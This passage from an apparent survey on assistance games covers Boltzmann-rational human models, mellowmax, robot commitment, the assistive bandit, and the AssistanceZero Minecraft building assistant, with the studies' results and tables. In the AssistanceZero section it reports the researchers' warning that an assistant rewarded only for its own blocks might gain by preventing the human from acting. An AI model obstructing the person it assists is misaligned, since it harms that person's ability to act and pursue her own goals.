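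Without the condition, value iteration over an unlimited horizon may not have a single answer. In an example with two states, γ = 0.98 and β = 16.55, Asadi and Littman found two sets of values that both satisfy the Boltzmann version of the Bellman equation. SARSA, a standard learning algorithm, kept moving between them and did not converge. The cooking game avoids this problem because it has a last turn, and the values are computed backward from there. But Malik and colleagues derive the error bound for their point-based solver by assuming that every backup is a contraction, meaning that it always brings two sets of values closer together. That assumption is doubtful for a Boltzmann human.

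A method that fails the condition can still work well in practice. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) reports that deep Q-networks got better test scores when the Boltzmann average replaced the maximum in their training targets.

Asadi and Littman propose a replacement called mellowmax:

mm(q) = (1/ω) · ln[(1/n) · Σ exp(ω·qᵢ)],

where ω plays a role similar to β. It never falls when a Q-value rises, and it curves upwards, so the pruning argument works for it too. A human whose average reward equals mm(q) would choose by the Boltzmann rule with a β that varies from state to state. With ω = 1, unlocking the side door raises the value of the fork for her from 2.36 to 2.43. A designer could therefore regain safe pruning by modelling the human in this way. Asadi and Littman designed the rule for learning algorithms, though, and offer no evidence that people choose like this.

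### One value function for each player

Kleine Büning and colleagues don't try to find the best commitment exactly. They give two approximate versions of value iteration, one for each kind of noise, that proceed as if a dominating policy existed. Because their human overlooks her later errors, she and the robot value the same state differently, so the algorithms keep a value V̂ for what she expects and a value V for what the pair will really earn. For a Boltzmann human, each pass does the following in every state:

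1. Compute her Q-values from V̂ for every pair of robot and human actions.
2. Turn them into action probabilities for each robot action.
3. Pick the robot action with the highest expected V under these probabilities.
4. Update V with her noisy behaviour, and V̂ as if she were about to take her best action.

The ε-greedy version works the same way, except that the human responds with her best action according to V̂, and the robot includes her random actions in the transition probabilities when it updates V. A planner for a human who foresees her errors would need only one value function, as in the cooking game.

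Neither algorithm solves the counterexamples. Both first decide what to do in the side passage, unlock the doors there, and end up with 2.76 and 0.181. They improve on a robot that expects a rational human when noise changes which action is locally best. If the wrong exit from the room lost 20 instead of 17.1, unlocking would make the room worth −0.2. The ε-greedy algorithm would keep the exits locked and earn 0.9 from the fork, while a robot that expected no slips would unlock them and earn −0.08.

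Kleine Büning and colleagues tested the algorithms in the maze and in randomly generated problems. The maze has 392 states (49 cells × 8 combinations of rewards still to collect). A move through an open door succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise takes the cart to a random neighbouring cell. The random problems have 200 states and four actions for each player. In both settings, the algorithms earned more than a robot that committed to its half of the best pair of policies. The advantage was larger for noisier Boltzmann humans and had almost disappeared at β = 20. Nobody computed the best possible commitment for these problems, so we can't tell how close the algorithms came to it.

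### Learning the reward by changing the maze

So far the robot has known where the rewards are. When it doesn't, it can use its control over the doors to find out. Suppose there is one reward, in either the north-east or the south-east corner, and both routes in the current maze begin with a step east. The human's first step then gives the robot no information about which corner holds the reward, even if it watches her take that step many times. If the robot builds a maze in which one route starts north and the other south, a single step can help it distinguish between the corners. With β = 10 and a difference of 0.3 in value between the right direction and the wrong one, that step shifts the odds by a factor of e³, or about 20.

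Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that, for a rational human, if the robot could give her actions any effects it liked, there would be an environment in which her best response revealed the whole reward function, except for its scale and a constant added everywhere. The robot has to know the reward already to build this environment, so it could use the method to check a guess in a single episode, but not to come up with the guess. The construction also leaves her exactly indifferent between her actions in all but one state. A robot that can only open doors has far less control over what her actions do.

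For a Boltzmann human, the robot updates a joint probability distribution over the reward and β after each episode, using all the routes it has seen her take and the maze in which she took each one. It samples from this distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, using a uniform prior over rewards and an exponential prior over β. It then averages the samples, computes a new policy for these averages with the approximate algorithm above, and commits to that policy in the next episode.

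The reward values must be non-negative and add up to 1, but the robot still can't separate β from the size of the differences between them, and its best policy doesn't require it to. (The paper also abbreviates the likelihood to exp(β × the sum of her Q-values), without the normalising sum. Taken literally, this would favour ever higher values of β, because none of the Q-values can be negative.)

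In the experiments, the simulated human had β = 10, which the robot didn't know. Episodes ended with probability 0.1 at each step, so the robot usually saw only a short route. For comparison, another robot repeatedly watched the same human in the first, randomly chosen maze. Both robots improved with more data, but on average over ten runs, the one that changed the maze learned much more from each route and lost less reward. Kleine Büning and colleagues conclude that a demonstration in a new environment is generally worth more than another in the old environment.

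The robot in these tests always committed to the policy that looked best for its current estimate, so the maze changed only because the estimate did. A robot that deliberately picked informative mazes might learn faster but earn less reward in the early episodes.

### A partner with a wrong model of the world

The ε-greedy human in the counterexample is wrong only about how reliably she carries out her own actions. Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues (2017) study the general case in *Multi-View Decision Processes*, where the human and the robot share a known reward but the human has the wrong transition probabilities. For instance, she may overestimate the risk of an accident and take over from a self-driving car that was driving well. The robot knows both the true probabilities and hers. It commits to a policy, and she responds with the policy that would be best if her probabilities were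 correct.

They prove that this game, too, may have no dominating policy that depends only on the current state. In their counterexample, the best policy depends on which states the players visited earlier, just as the robot in the maze remembers how the cart entered the side passage. This happens because the human's action now depends on everything the robot has committed to do later, so the current state doesn't contain all the relevant information. They also show that finding the best commitment is NP-hard, so an efficient method for the general problem is unlikely to exist.

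Their own algorithm is approximate and works backwards. For each action the human could take in a state, it considers the random mixtures of robot actions that, according to her model, would lead her to choose that action, and finds the best one. It then keeps the best of these mixtures across all her actions. The resulting policy is subgame perfect, meaning that the robot's later choices are optimal from every state it might reach. This is usually desirable, but it prevents the robot from committing to keep a door locked when unlocking it would help.

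Dimitrakakis and colleagues tested the algorithm in two simulations in which the human can override the robot but incurs a penalty for doing so. In one, the players share control of a car on a motorway where the faster lanes are riskier, and the human overestimates the probability of an accident, in some tests by a factor of 25. In the other, the players look for food on a 5-by-5 grid while keeping a shelter from collapsing. Robots that knew the human's model did much better than a robot that assumed her model was correct. Allowing random mixtures improved the results slightly further, as it did in the room with two exits.

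When the penalty for overriding was small, the robot that assumed she had the right model did worse than one that adopted her wrong model. She kept overriding the first robot, incurring the penalty each time, and ended up driving the way the second robot would have driven. Larger penalties made her override less often and brought the results closer to the best possible ones.

They also prove that a robot loses at most 2d/(1−γ)² by ignoring her mistake, where d is the largest difference between the true transition probabilities and hers, summed over next states. At γ = 0.95, the value used in the simulations, this bound is 800d. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 20 in total, so the bound is informative only if d is below 0.025.

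This assumes that the robot knows what the human believes. In *Multi-view Sequential Games*, Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues (2017) found in experiments that the robot's picture of the human's model can be useful even if it isn't accurate. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (2022) extends the approach to situations that the players can't fully observe. The robot also learns the human's model, and the penalty she incurs for overriding the robot, by interacting with her.

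## The assistive bandit: a human who explores because she does not know what she likes

The humans in the kitchen and the maze all knew what they wanted, even when they made mistakes or misjudged their surroundings. Someone new to a country may not know which local dishes she likes, so she orders several to find out. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan and colleagues study how a robot can help her. They find that a human who chooses well on her own is not always the easiest to help, because the robot's help depends on how much her choices reveal about what she has experienced.

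### A reward that neither player knows

Chan's undergraduate thesis, *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2017), had already changed the CIRL game to allow for a human who does not know what she likes. The states, actions, transitions and reward function stay the same, but neither player sees θ. The human sees the reward after each step, and the robot sees only what she does. CIRL is the special case in which she learns θ from the first reward.

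A human's preferences can change without being unknown to her. In the repeated game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, her preferences may change in every round, but she always sees the current θ before she acts. The assistant in this game also sees the reward.

In one of Chan's examples, a person prefers either tea or coffee, with equal probability. Each morning her favourite is worth 1 to her and the other drink 0, and making a drink herself subtracts 0.1. The robot can make a drink before she wakes up or leave the choice to her. If she knows which drink she prefers, the robot should wait one morning, see what she makes, and make the same drink every day after that. If she doesn't know, her first choice is random, and a robot that follows this strategy will keep making that drink forever.

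Over 15 days, the copying robot earns 7.4 on average, while a robot that never does anything earns 13. The best robot makes a drink on the first morning so that she can find out which she likes, lets her choose on the second, and makes her choice from then on. It earns 14.4. (These totals are arithmetic from Chan's payoffs.)

The assistive bandit is a simpler game of this kind, in which nothing carries over between rounds except what the players have learned. The arms of the bandit can stand for dishes. Each round has three steps:

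1. The human suggests a dish, based on what she has eaten so far and how much she enjoyed it.
2. The robot serves that dish or a different one.
3. The human eats it and learns its reward, which the robot doesn't see.

The team's regret is the average reward it loses by not serving the best dish every time. Chan and colleagues also define an inverse bandit, in which the robot only watches the human choose and tries to infer how much she likes each dish.

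### Curry three times, then stew

An invented example shows how far the inference can go wrong. The human chooses her own dinner while the robot watches. Stew is familiar and always worth 0.5 to her. Curry is new, and on any evening it is worth 1 if she enjoys it and 0 if she doesn't. The robot considers it equally likely that she would enjoy curry on 80% of evenings or on 20%, which would make it either clearly better or clearly worse than stew. Over four evenings she picks curry, curry, curry and stew.

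Suppose the robot believes that she knows her tastes but chooses at random with probability ε = 0.2. It then expects her to pick her favourite 90% of the time. Each curry she picks multiplies the odds that she prefers curry by 9, and each stew divides them by 9, so after the four evenings the odds are 81 to 1 for curry.

Now suppose the robot knows that she is a greedy learner. She starts with curry, always picks the dish with the better average so far, and stays with the last dish if they tie. She must have enjoyed the first curry, or she would have switched after one evening. She must have disliked the next two, because otherwise her average for curry would still be at least 0.5. The probability of these three outcomes is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032 if she is a curry-lover and 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128 if she isn't. The odds are therefore 4 to 1 for stew.

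If she eats stew for nine more evenings, the robot that expects slips switches to favouring stew, at odds of 4.8 million to 1. The robot that models her learning stays at 4 to 1 for stew, because she has learned nothing more about curry. A greedy learner who would enjoy curry on 80% of evenings still has a 25% chance of giving it up for good after a run of bad luck. A robot that can also decide what to serve should therefore offer her curry again. Another evening of curry lowers her expected reward by 0.18, while failing to discover that she likes it lowers her expected reward by 0.3 every evening from then on.

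### Helping someone who knows and someone who is learning

Chan and colleagues first consider a human who knows the best dish but slips. Her suggestions are independent, and she suggests the best dish with probability f\* and each other dish i with a lower probability fᵢ. A robot that always serves her most frequent suggestion so far has a total expected regret of at most

Σ (μ\* − μᵢ) / (√f\* − √fᵢ)²,

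where μ\* and μᵢ are the average rewards of the best dish and dish i, and the sum runs over the other dishes. The proof shows that the chance of dish i still leading the count after t rounds is at most exp(−t(√f\* − √fᵢ)²), and adds these chances up over all rounds. With two dishes and ε = 0.2, the robot serves the wrong dish at most 2.5 times on average, however long the game lasts.

No strategy in an ordinary bandit can guarantee this, because regret grows at least with the logarithm of the number of rounds, even for a player who sees every reward. A robot that helps a learner has a task at least as hard, because it knows less about the dishes than a player who can taste them.

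Helping a learner can still succeed. Suppose she suggests the dish with the best average so far more often than any other. Chan and colleagues prove that some robot can then make the team consistent, which means that the average regret per round goes to zero. Their robot reserves some rounds for each dish, for example by alternating between curry and stew on evenings 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In all other rounds it serves her most frequent suggestion. The reserved evenings never stop, so her averages approach the true values, and eventually the best dish leads the count. They also become rare, with only ten in the first 1,000 evenings, so their effect on the average regret disappears. (The total regret may still grow without limit.)

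Without the reserved evenings, the robot can lock in a bad dish. Suppose our greedy learner would enjoy curry 80% of the time, and the robot serves her most frequent suggestion, or the latest if there is a tie. If she dislikes her first curry, which happens with probability 0.2, she suggests stew on the second evening. This ties the count, so the robot serves stew. From then on she only eats stew, so her average for curry never changes and she never suggests it again. The team loses at least 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 per evening on average, forever. Chan and colleagues' proof uses a similar bandit, with one known and one unknown arm.

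The greedy learner could have made the same mistake alone. An ε-greedy learner, however, occasionally suggests a random dish. If ε = 0.1, she suggests curry on one evening in twenty after the first bad curry. Alone, she would eat it, and its average would eventually overtake stew's, which would correct the mistake. The copying robot treats these suggestions as slips and serves stew instead. In this example, there is a 90% chance that it will never serve her curry again.

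### A poor learner who is easy to help

Suppose she either enjoys or dislikes each meal and follows a rule called win-stay-lose-shift. If she enjoyed her last meal, she asks for the same dish again, and if not, she asks for a different one at random. This is a poor way to choose. If there are two dishes, one she enjoys 80% of the time and one she enjoys 40% of the time, she will eat the worse dish on a quarter of evenings, however much experience she has.

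Her rule lets a robot work out every reward, though. If the robot served curry yesterday and she asks for curry today, she enjoyed it, and if she asks for anything else, she didn't. The robot can therefore treat her suggestions only as reports and follow the best strategy for an ordinary bandit. Chan and colleagues prove that the team can match the lowest regret possible for a player who sees the rewards. As with some of the biased humans earlier, choosing worse can make her easier to understand. The proof assumes that she always follows her rule, since a random suggestion would give the robot a false report.

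A person could also report her rewards with a code that has nothing to do with her next meal, such as asking for curry after every good dinner and stew after every bad one. Chan and colleagues express the general requirement as mutual information, the number of bits by which her suggestions reduce the robot's uncertainty about the best dish. If there are N dishes and the robot serves a wrong one in round t with probability at most f(t), her suggestions up to then must carry at least

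(1 − f(t)) · log₂ N − 1

bits about which dish is best. This follows from Fano's inequality, which limits how often anyone can guess a hidden value correctly from limited information. Her suggestions can't contain more information about the best dish than her own meals do, so she must also have tasted enough.

With four dishes and an error rate of 10%, the bound is 0.8 bits. The bound is loose because the 1 stands for the largest possible uncertainty about whether the robot is right. At an error rate of 10%, that uncertainty is only 0.47 bits, and the exact form of Fano's inequality raises the requirement to 1.37 bits. For two dishes, the simplified bound is never above zero, so it sets no requirement.

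### Planning for a human with a memory

Chan's thesis shows that the robot faces a POMDP if the human's way of learning is fixed and the robot knows it. The hidden state includes θ and everything she remembers that affects her choices. With four dishes and 50 meals, there are about 264 million possible combinations of good and bad meal counts for the dishes. Malik and colleagues' faster Bellman update doesn't help, because it derives her choices from Q-values that she doesn't know.

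Finding the best strategy for both players is harder still. The coordinator that solved the CIRL game relied on θ being the only private information. Here the human receives new private information with every reward, and the robot must track what she believes. Chan notes that the general problem is NEXP-hard, so the known methods take doubly exponential time. Chan also notes that limiting the human's memory turns the problem back into a POMDP.

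The experiments in the thesis and the later paper mainly used a recurrent neural network, which updates an internal memory after each round. It was trained with simulated humans, and the training algorithm had access to their rewards but the robot did not. In the thesis, a version of POMCP solved the tea-or-coffee game almost perfectly. In a 15-round game with four arms, POMCP helped only the win-stay-lose-shift human and made the other four kinds do worse. The neural network raised the win-stay-lose-shift human's average reward from 8.48 to 9.94, where the best possible score was 10.25. It raised an ε-greedy learner's average only from 9.19 to 9.42.

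### Five learners and one human who knows

Chan and colleagues' main experiments use four dishes and 50 rounds. The human enjoys each dish with its own unknown probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Always serving the best dish would earn a total reward of 40 on average.

They first tested how well a robot could infer these four probabilities from only five choices. The table gives the log-density that the robot's belief assigns to the true values. A robot that learned nothing would score 0.

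| Simulated human | How she chooses | Robot has the right model | Robot expects slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy learner | Best average so far, sometimes a random dish | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | Repeats a dish only if she enjoyed it last time | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Thompson sampling | Each dish with the probability that it is the best, given her experience | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| Upper credible limit (UCL) | Highest optimistic estimate, with some noise | 0.03 | −0.30 |
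| Gittins index | Weighs learning against reward in the best way for an endless discounted game | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Knows but slips | Best dish, sometimes a random one | 1.55 | 1.55 |

With three of the five learners, the robot that expected slips had a worse estimate than if it had ignored the human's choices. Even a robot with the right model learned almost nothing from five choices by humans who used Thompson sampling or UCL, because both methods vary their choices a lot at the start.

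Chan and colleagues next tested the full assistive game. They trained one robot for each kind of human, then paired every robot with every human. The table shows the change in total reward compared with having no robot, averaged over 100,000 games. Each column is a robot, labelled by the kind of human it trained with.

| Real human | Knows but slips | ε-greedy learner | Win-stay-lose-shift | Thompson | UCL | Gittins |
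|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows but slips | 1.46 | 0.24 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.28 | −3.09 |
| ε-greedy learner | −3.95 | 2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | −1.97 | 0.94 | 3.75 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.21 |
| Thompson | −0.19 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.44 | −1.53 |
| UCL | 1.28 | 1.76 | −1.19 | 2.51 | 2.43 | 0.74 |
| Gittins | −1.50 | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 |

The right robot helped every learner except the Gittins learner, who already plays almost perfectly. The win-stay-lose-shift human gained the most. Her regret fell from about 7.3 to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best human without a robot, as the theory predicts.

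The robot that expected slips did harm in four cases out of five. The ε-greedy learner lost the most, 3.95, or about a tenth of what the best dish would have earned. This fits the curry example, in which the robot suppresses the suggestions the human needs to make to learn what she likes.

A wrong model of how a human learns can also do harm. Only the robot that trained with the ε-greedy learner improved her results. It also improved the results of every other human except the Gittins one, so it would be a sensible default for a designer who doesn't know how someone learns. Chan and colleagues write that the robot that trained with the Gittins human hurts performance across the board, although their figures show a gain of 0.74 with UCL.

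Some of these differences come from imperfect training. A robot can always copy the human's suggestions, so an optimal robot would never leave the Gittins human worse off, yet the one that trained with her left her 0.71 worse off. Thompson sampling also did slightly better with a robot that had trained with a different learner than with its own. Differences of a few tenths are therefore weak evidence about which human model is better.

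Chan and colleagues also checked whether humans were easier to help when their choices were more informative. They measured the mutual information between each human's first five choices and the best dish, and included several versions of the ε-greedy and Thompson learners with different amounts of randomness. Higher mutual information correlated with lower team regret (r = −0.82, p < 0.001), and less random learners were generally easier to help.

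### Explore, observe, exploit

In another version of the game, the robot moves first and either serves a dish itself or lets the human choose one. It learns about her tastes only when it lets her choose, so it has to give up some control to get information. The trained robot first served all the dishes about equally often, which gave her a good idea of how much she liked each one. Then it let her choose for a while and watched. For the remaining rounds, it served the dish it inferred was her favourite. A robot trained with a human who already knew her tastes had no initial exploration phase.

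The thesis found the same pattern with tea and coffee, and the length of each phase depended on the human. If she could identify her favourite after one drink, the robot made one drink and then let her choose once. If she expected so little of both drinks that she would stick with whichever she tried first, the robot made both before it let her choose. If she knew her favourite after one drink but didn't always make it, the robot watched at least two choices before it took over.

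The win-stay-lose-shift human is less useful to the robot when the robot moves first. It can no longer treat her suggestion as a report and serve something else, because she eats whatever she chooses. The robot still reduced regret for her and for the ε-greedy and UCL learners, both in this version and in one where human and robot took turns. In almost every case, a robot that expected slips did worse than one that did nothing.

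None of these experiments involved real people, and Chan and colleagues list this as a major limitation. They also note that the bandit has no changing state, whereas in a real kitchen today's dinner affects which ingredients are left for tomorrow.

### Inferring what a learner wants from how she improves

The inverse bandit has a counterpart in tasks with many steps. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, describe a Frenchman who watches a Japanese friend learn a board game from her grandfather. He doesn't know the rules or speak the language, but he sees her strategy improve. He might infer from her improvements what counts as winning, and could then play better than she does.

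Their method assumes that she improves in a particular way. Given her current policy π₁, she works out the soft Q-value of each action on the assumption that she will go on behaving as before. Her new policy π₂ is the Boltzmann policy for those values. Jacq and colleagues prove that the observer can reverse this step. Up to potential shaping, the reward for action a in state s is

(1/β) · [ln π₂(a | s) + γ · E KL(π₁ ‖ π₂)],

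where the KL divergence compares her old and new policies in the next state, and E averages over the states that may come next. Two consecutive policies are therefore enough, if the observer knows them exactly and also knows β, γ and the transition probabilities.

In a small grid world, a learner scored −19.7 with its initial random policy and 0.72 after one improvement. An observer that recovered the reward from these two policies and then planned with it scored 5.68, the maximum. When the observer saw only 1,000 steps from each policy, it still beat three of four kinds of learner. It scored 3.65, slightly below the 3.99 of the fourth, a Q-learner, which is a standard learning algorithm that doesn't improve in the way the observer assumes.

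Jacq and colleagues also tested the method on simulated robots that were learning to move. On a scale where 0 is the learner's first observed policy and 1 is its last, the observer scored between 1.40 and 1.54 on three tasks, but −0.99 on the fourth, a one-legged hopper. The researchers suspect that the learner fell over so often at the beginning that the method inferred a reward for lying on the ground.

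Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, object that people don't improve steadily, because their mistakes sometimes make them worse for a while. They assume only that the learner adjusts her policy in the direction that increases her expected reward. Each change in the policy's parameters is then the learning rate times a gradient that depends linearly on the reward weights, so the observer can find the weights by least squares. If the observer sees only her behaviour, it estimates each policy by imitation, then alternates between estimating the learning rates and the weights. The method also recovered a useful reward for the hopper, and in the grid world it worked even for learners that don't follow the gradient.

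The two assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a human chooses between curry and stew every evening, and she goes from picking curry on 20% of evenings to 30%. Jacq and colleagues would infer that she prefers stew, because they assume her new policy is already the Boltzmann policy for her tastes, while Ramponi and colleagues would infer that she prefers curry, because they assume she is moving towards what she likes. If she then starts picking curry on 40% of evenings, only gradual learning can explain it, because under Jacq and colleagues' assumption, her policy in a single repeated choice would not change again after the first improvement.

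Both methods work with groups of observations, each from a fixed policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) studies a learner who updates her policy by gradient steps as she interacts with the environment, but requires the observer to know her learning rate. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) also study the problem in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*.

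### Shoppers who don't yet know what matters to them

Recent work on shopping assistants deals with the same kind of human. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, point out that most AI agents ask questions as if the user already knew all the answers. Someone buying her first hiking boots can't say how deep the tread should be if she has never thought about it. In their model, the user has a fixed preference for every feature of a product but is aware of only a few at first. What makes her aware of another depends on the feature:

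- A question is enough for features such as price.
- For others, such as the neckline of a sweater, she may need to see examples.
- Technical features, such as the type of fabric, may require an explanation.

In a study with 25 people shopping for an imaginary sweater, every participant asked for examples or an explanation at least once. Participants could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. They differed in which features they needed help with.

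Saracay and colleagues then tested five language models with simulated shoppers who each wanted a particular item. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the item 94.3% of the time when it received all the shopper's preferences at the start. When it had to help the shopper discover those preferences in up to five turns of conversation, the shopper chose the right item only 27.6% of the time. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% with shoppers who could answer every question and 27.7% with those who couldn't. The models asked many questions and showed examples, but hardly ever explained anything. When the researchers replaced one smaller model's descriptions of its examples with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

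These models now have successors. Unlike real shoppers, the simulated ones form a preference after a single example or explanation and never revise it, which makes them easier to help. They also learn from descriptions, whereas the human in the assistive bandit has to try each dish and may be unlucky.

People may not ask for what would help them most. *When and How to Ask* (2026) surveyed 328 people and found that they mostly chose questions about attributes when their preferences were vague, and concrete items when their preferences were clearer. But the shoppers in the sweater study often needed to see items before they could answer questions about attributes. The survey recorded which approach people chose, and a person can prefer a question that she can't yet answer well.

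An assistant can also prevent someone from learning what she likes. *How do you know you won't like it* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer who estimates the value of each good from how much she enjoyed the bundles she consumed. Suppose she thinks tomatoes are worth 3 to her and bread 1, when tomatoes are actually worth 1 and bread 3. If she always gets them together, she expects 4 and receives 4 on average, so nothing corrects her mistake. A robot that shares her reward has a reason to serve each alone, which would reveal the mistake, but a seller who profits from it has a reason to keep bundling them.

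Della Lena and colleagues show that even a seller who doesn't know what the consumer gets wrong can slow her learning, most effectively by continuing to offer bundles of goods that she already consumes often and together. A robot that always serves the human's most frequent suggestion also gives her more of what she already knows, even though it gains nothing from her ignorance.

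## Building in Minecraft: human models in large assistance games

Exact value iteration took five seconds for a kitchen with three ingredients, and it is infeasible for a house. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft, a game in which players place and break cubic blocks. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, far too many for the assistant to keep a probability for each or to compare α-vectors. A neural network replaces both methods. It is trained on simulated games, so what it learns about people depends on the simulated human it plays with.

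### The building game

The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each either empty or filled with one of nine kinds of block. The human knows the target house, which is the reward parameter θ, but the assistant sees only the blocks and the human's actions. On every step, each player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Each has more than 20,000 possible actions, though only a few are valid at any moment.

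Both players earn 1 for a correct action and lose 1 for a wrong one. If the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that an empty cell should hold stone and a 30% chance that it should stay empty, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Digging the foundation requires much less knowledge of the goal than adding the final decorations.

Laidlaw and colleagues fix a model of the human that gives the probability of each of her actions based on her goal and the game so far, so the assistant faces a POMDP. The modeled human reacts to what the assistant has done but not to what it plans to do. Keeping a door locked, as in the maze, would be pointless with her, because a commitment about later steps can't change how often she errs now. Real players may well behave differently once they notice that the assistant finishes roofs.

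### Tree search with a learned belief

The researchers first tried PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it earns. The assistant trained this way mostly learned to do nothing. Early in training, most blocks the assistant places are wrong and lose reward, and the human's actions add noise to their shared reward.

Their new algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining tree search with a neural network. AlphaZero can look ahead because it knows the rules. The assistant can't, since the next state depends on what the human does and the reward depends on a house it hasn't seen. Its network therefore predicts four things: which of its own actions are promising, how much reward is still to come, what the human will do next, and which block belongs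 in each cell. Each simulation then works like this:

1. Choose the assistant action with the highest score, which is its estimated value plus c × p(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)). Here p(a) is the network's initial probability for the action, N counts earlier visits to this situation, and N(a) counts how often the search has tried the action there.
2. Draw a human action from the network's prediction.
3. Estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted house.
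4. Continue until the search reaches a new situation, and use the network's estimate for the reward still to come.
5. Update the estimated values along the path.

The adapted POMCP planner in the cooking game sampled a dish at the start of each simulation and kept separate estimates of the human's Q-values for each dish. AssistanceZero predicts the human's next action directly, without sampling a house, and then updates its estimate of the house. Separate probabilities for each cell are enough to calculate the reward because placing or breaking a block changes only one cell.

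The order of these predictions matters. Suppose the assistant is 50% sure that stone belongs in an empty cell. If it places stone there itself, the expected reward is 0. If the human places it, her action is evidence that it belongs there, so the expected reward is higher. The search therefore estimates the reward for the assistant's action using the belief from before the human's move, and the reward for her action using the belief updated after that move.

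The training penalty grows as the network gives less probability to the true house. This pushes its prediction towards the Bayesian posterior for the simulated human, without anyone having to write down a likelihood. The more often she makes mistakes, the less the network learns to infer from a single block. Training takes 500 rounds, each running 64 steps in each of 256 parallel games. The total is 8.2 million steps, or about 5,500 full-length games, which is too many for a real person to take her place.

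The table shows results with a simulated human who imitates real players, on houses that the assistant had not seen in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the human | House built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The best version of PPO rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the human from acting. AssistanceZero did just as well with search switched off after training, so its advantage doesn't come from extra computation during play. In a smaller test, the assistant built 25.2% of the house with a memory of earlier steps and −0.6% without one.

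### Eight models of a builder

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models of three types. Two maximise reward. One of these uses PPO with a bonus for varied actions, which approximates a Boltzmann human, and the other uses AlphaZero. Three more imitate real players, using recordings of 18 games by five people. In half of the games the person played alone, and in the other half an experienced player assisted. One model learned from the solo games, one from the assisted games and one from both.

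The last three models combine imitation and reward with a method called piKL. It runs a tree search that starts from the imitator's probabilities and shifts them towards actions that earn more. In its simplest form, the result is

P(a) ∝ P_imitation(a) × exp(β·Q(a)),

which is the Boltzmann human again if the imitator considers all actions equally likely. (Tree search only approximates this kind of compromise.)

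The next table gives each model's cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln P(a) over the actions people took (lower is better), and how much of the house the model finishes alone. The imitation and piKL models in the table learned from all 18 games.

| Human model | Cross-entropy, people alone | Cross-entropy, people with an assistant | House done after 5 min | After 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
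| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 42% | 95% |

A cross-entropy of 1.89 means the imitator typically gave the real action a probability of about 15%. A uniform guess over 20,000 actions would score 9.9, so the PPO model predicted people's actions worse than chance. Laidlaw and colleagues take the poor results of the two reward-maximising models as evidence against modelling people as rational or Boltzmann-rational.

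That conclusion is too broad for the Boltzmann model, since nobody fitted its noise to the players. In theory, the bonus the researchers used corresponds to a β of about 33 when a correct block is worth 1, although details of PPO's training can change this. Earlier experiments had already shown how much damage an excessive β can do. For the piKL models, the researchers did tune the weight on reward to match real players. The combined model built 60% of the house in five minutes with a higher weight and 36% with a lower one. They chose the value in between, which came closest to the players' 42%.

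The recordings also contain evidence that players' errors are not independent. Without the player's previous action as an input, the imitator's cross-entropy rose from 1.89 to 2.40. The ε-greedy and Boltzmann models both treat each action as independent of the last one, given the state and goal. A robot using either model here would count a run of related mistakes as several separate pieces of evidence.

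To find out which human model produces the best assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant with each model and tested every assistant with all eight simulated humans. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall, and the two reward-maximising models produced the worst. However, six of the eight simulated humans learned from the same five players, which gives an advantage to assistants trained with those players' data.

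The imitator predicted single actions best but wasn't the best training partner. Its small errors add up over a game and lead it into situations that the real players never reached, so it builds too slowly. In Milli and Dragan's teaching experiment, too, the model that best predicted people's actions did not lead to the best inferences.

### Other assistants and real players

The researchers then trained a new assistant with the combined piKL model and compared it with two others that resemble common AI products. The first learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict the human's next action without seeing the goal, and it acted when it was confident, much like a program that autocompletes code. The second started from the first one's network and learned to imitate the experienced player who had assisted in the recordings.

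The simulated human placed or broke 245 blocks when building alone, 240 with the autocomplete assistant, and 241 with the imitation assistant. AssistanceZero reduced this to 179 and built 26% of the house itself. But it trained with the same simulated human it was then tested with, while the imitation assistant had only nine recorded games of a person assisting to learn from. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well imitation would do with as much data as language models get.

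In a harder test, sixteen people each built one house five times. After a practice build, they worked alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human, in varying order. They didn't know which assistant was which. They rated the imitation assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the experienced human's at 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided).

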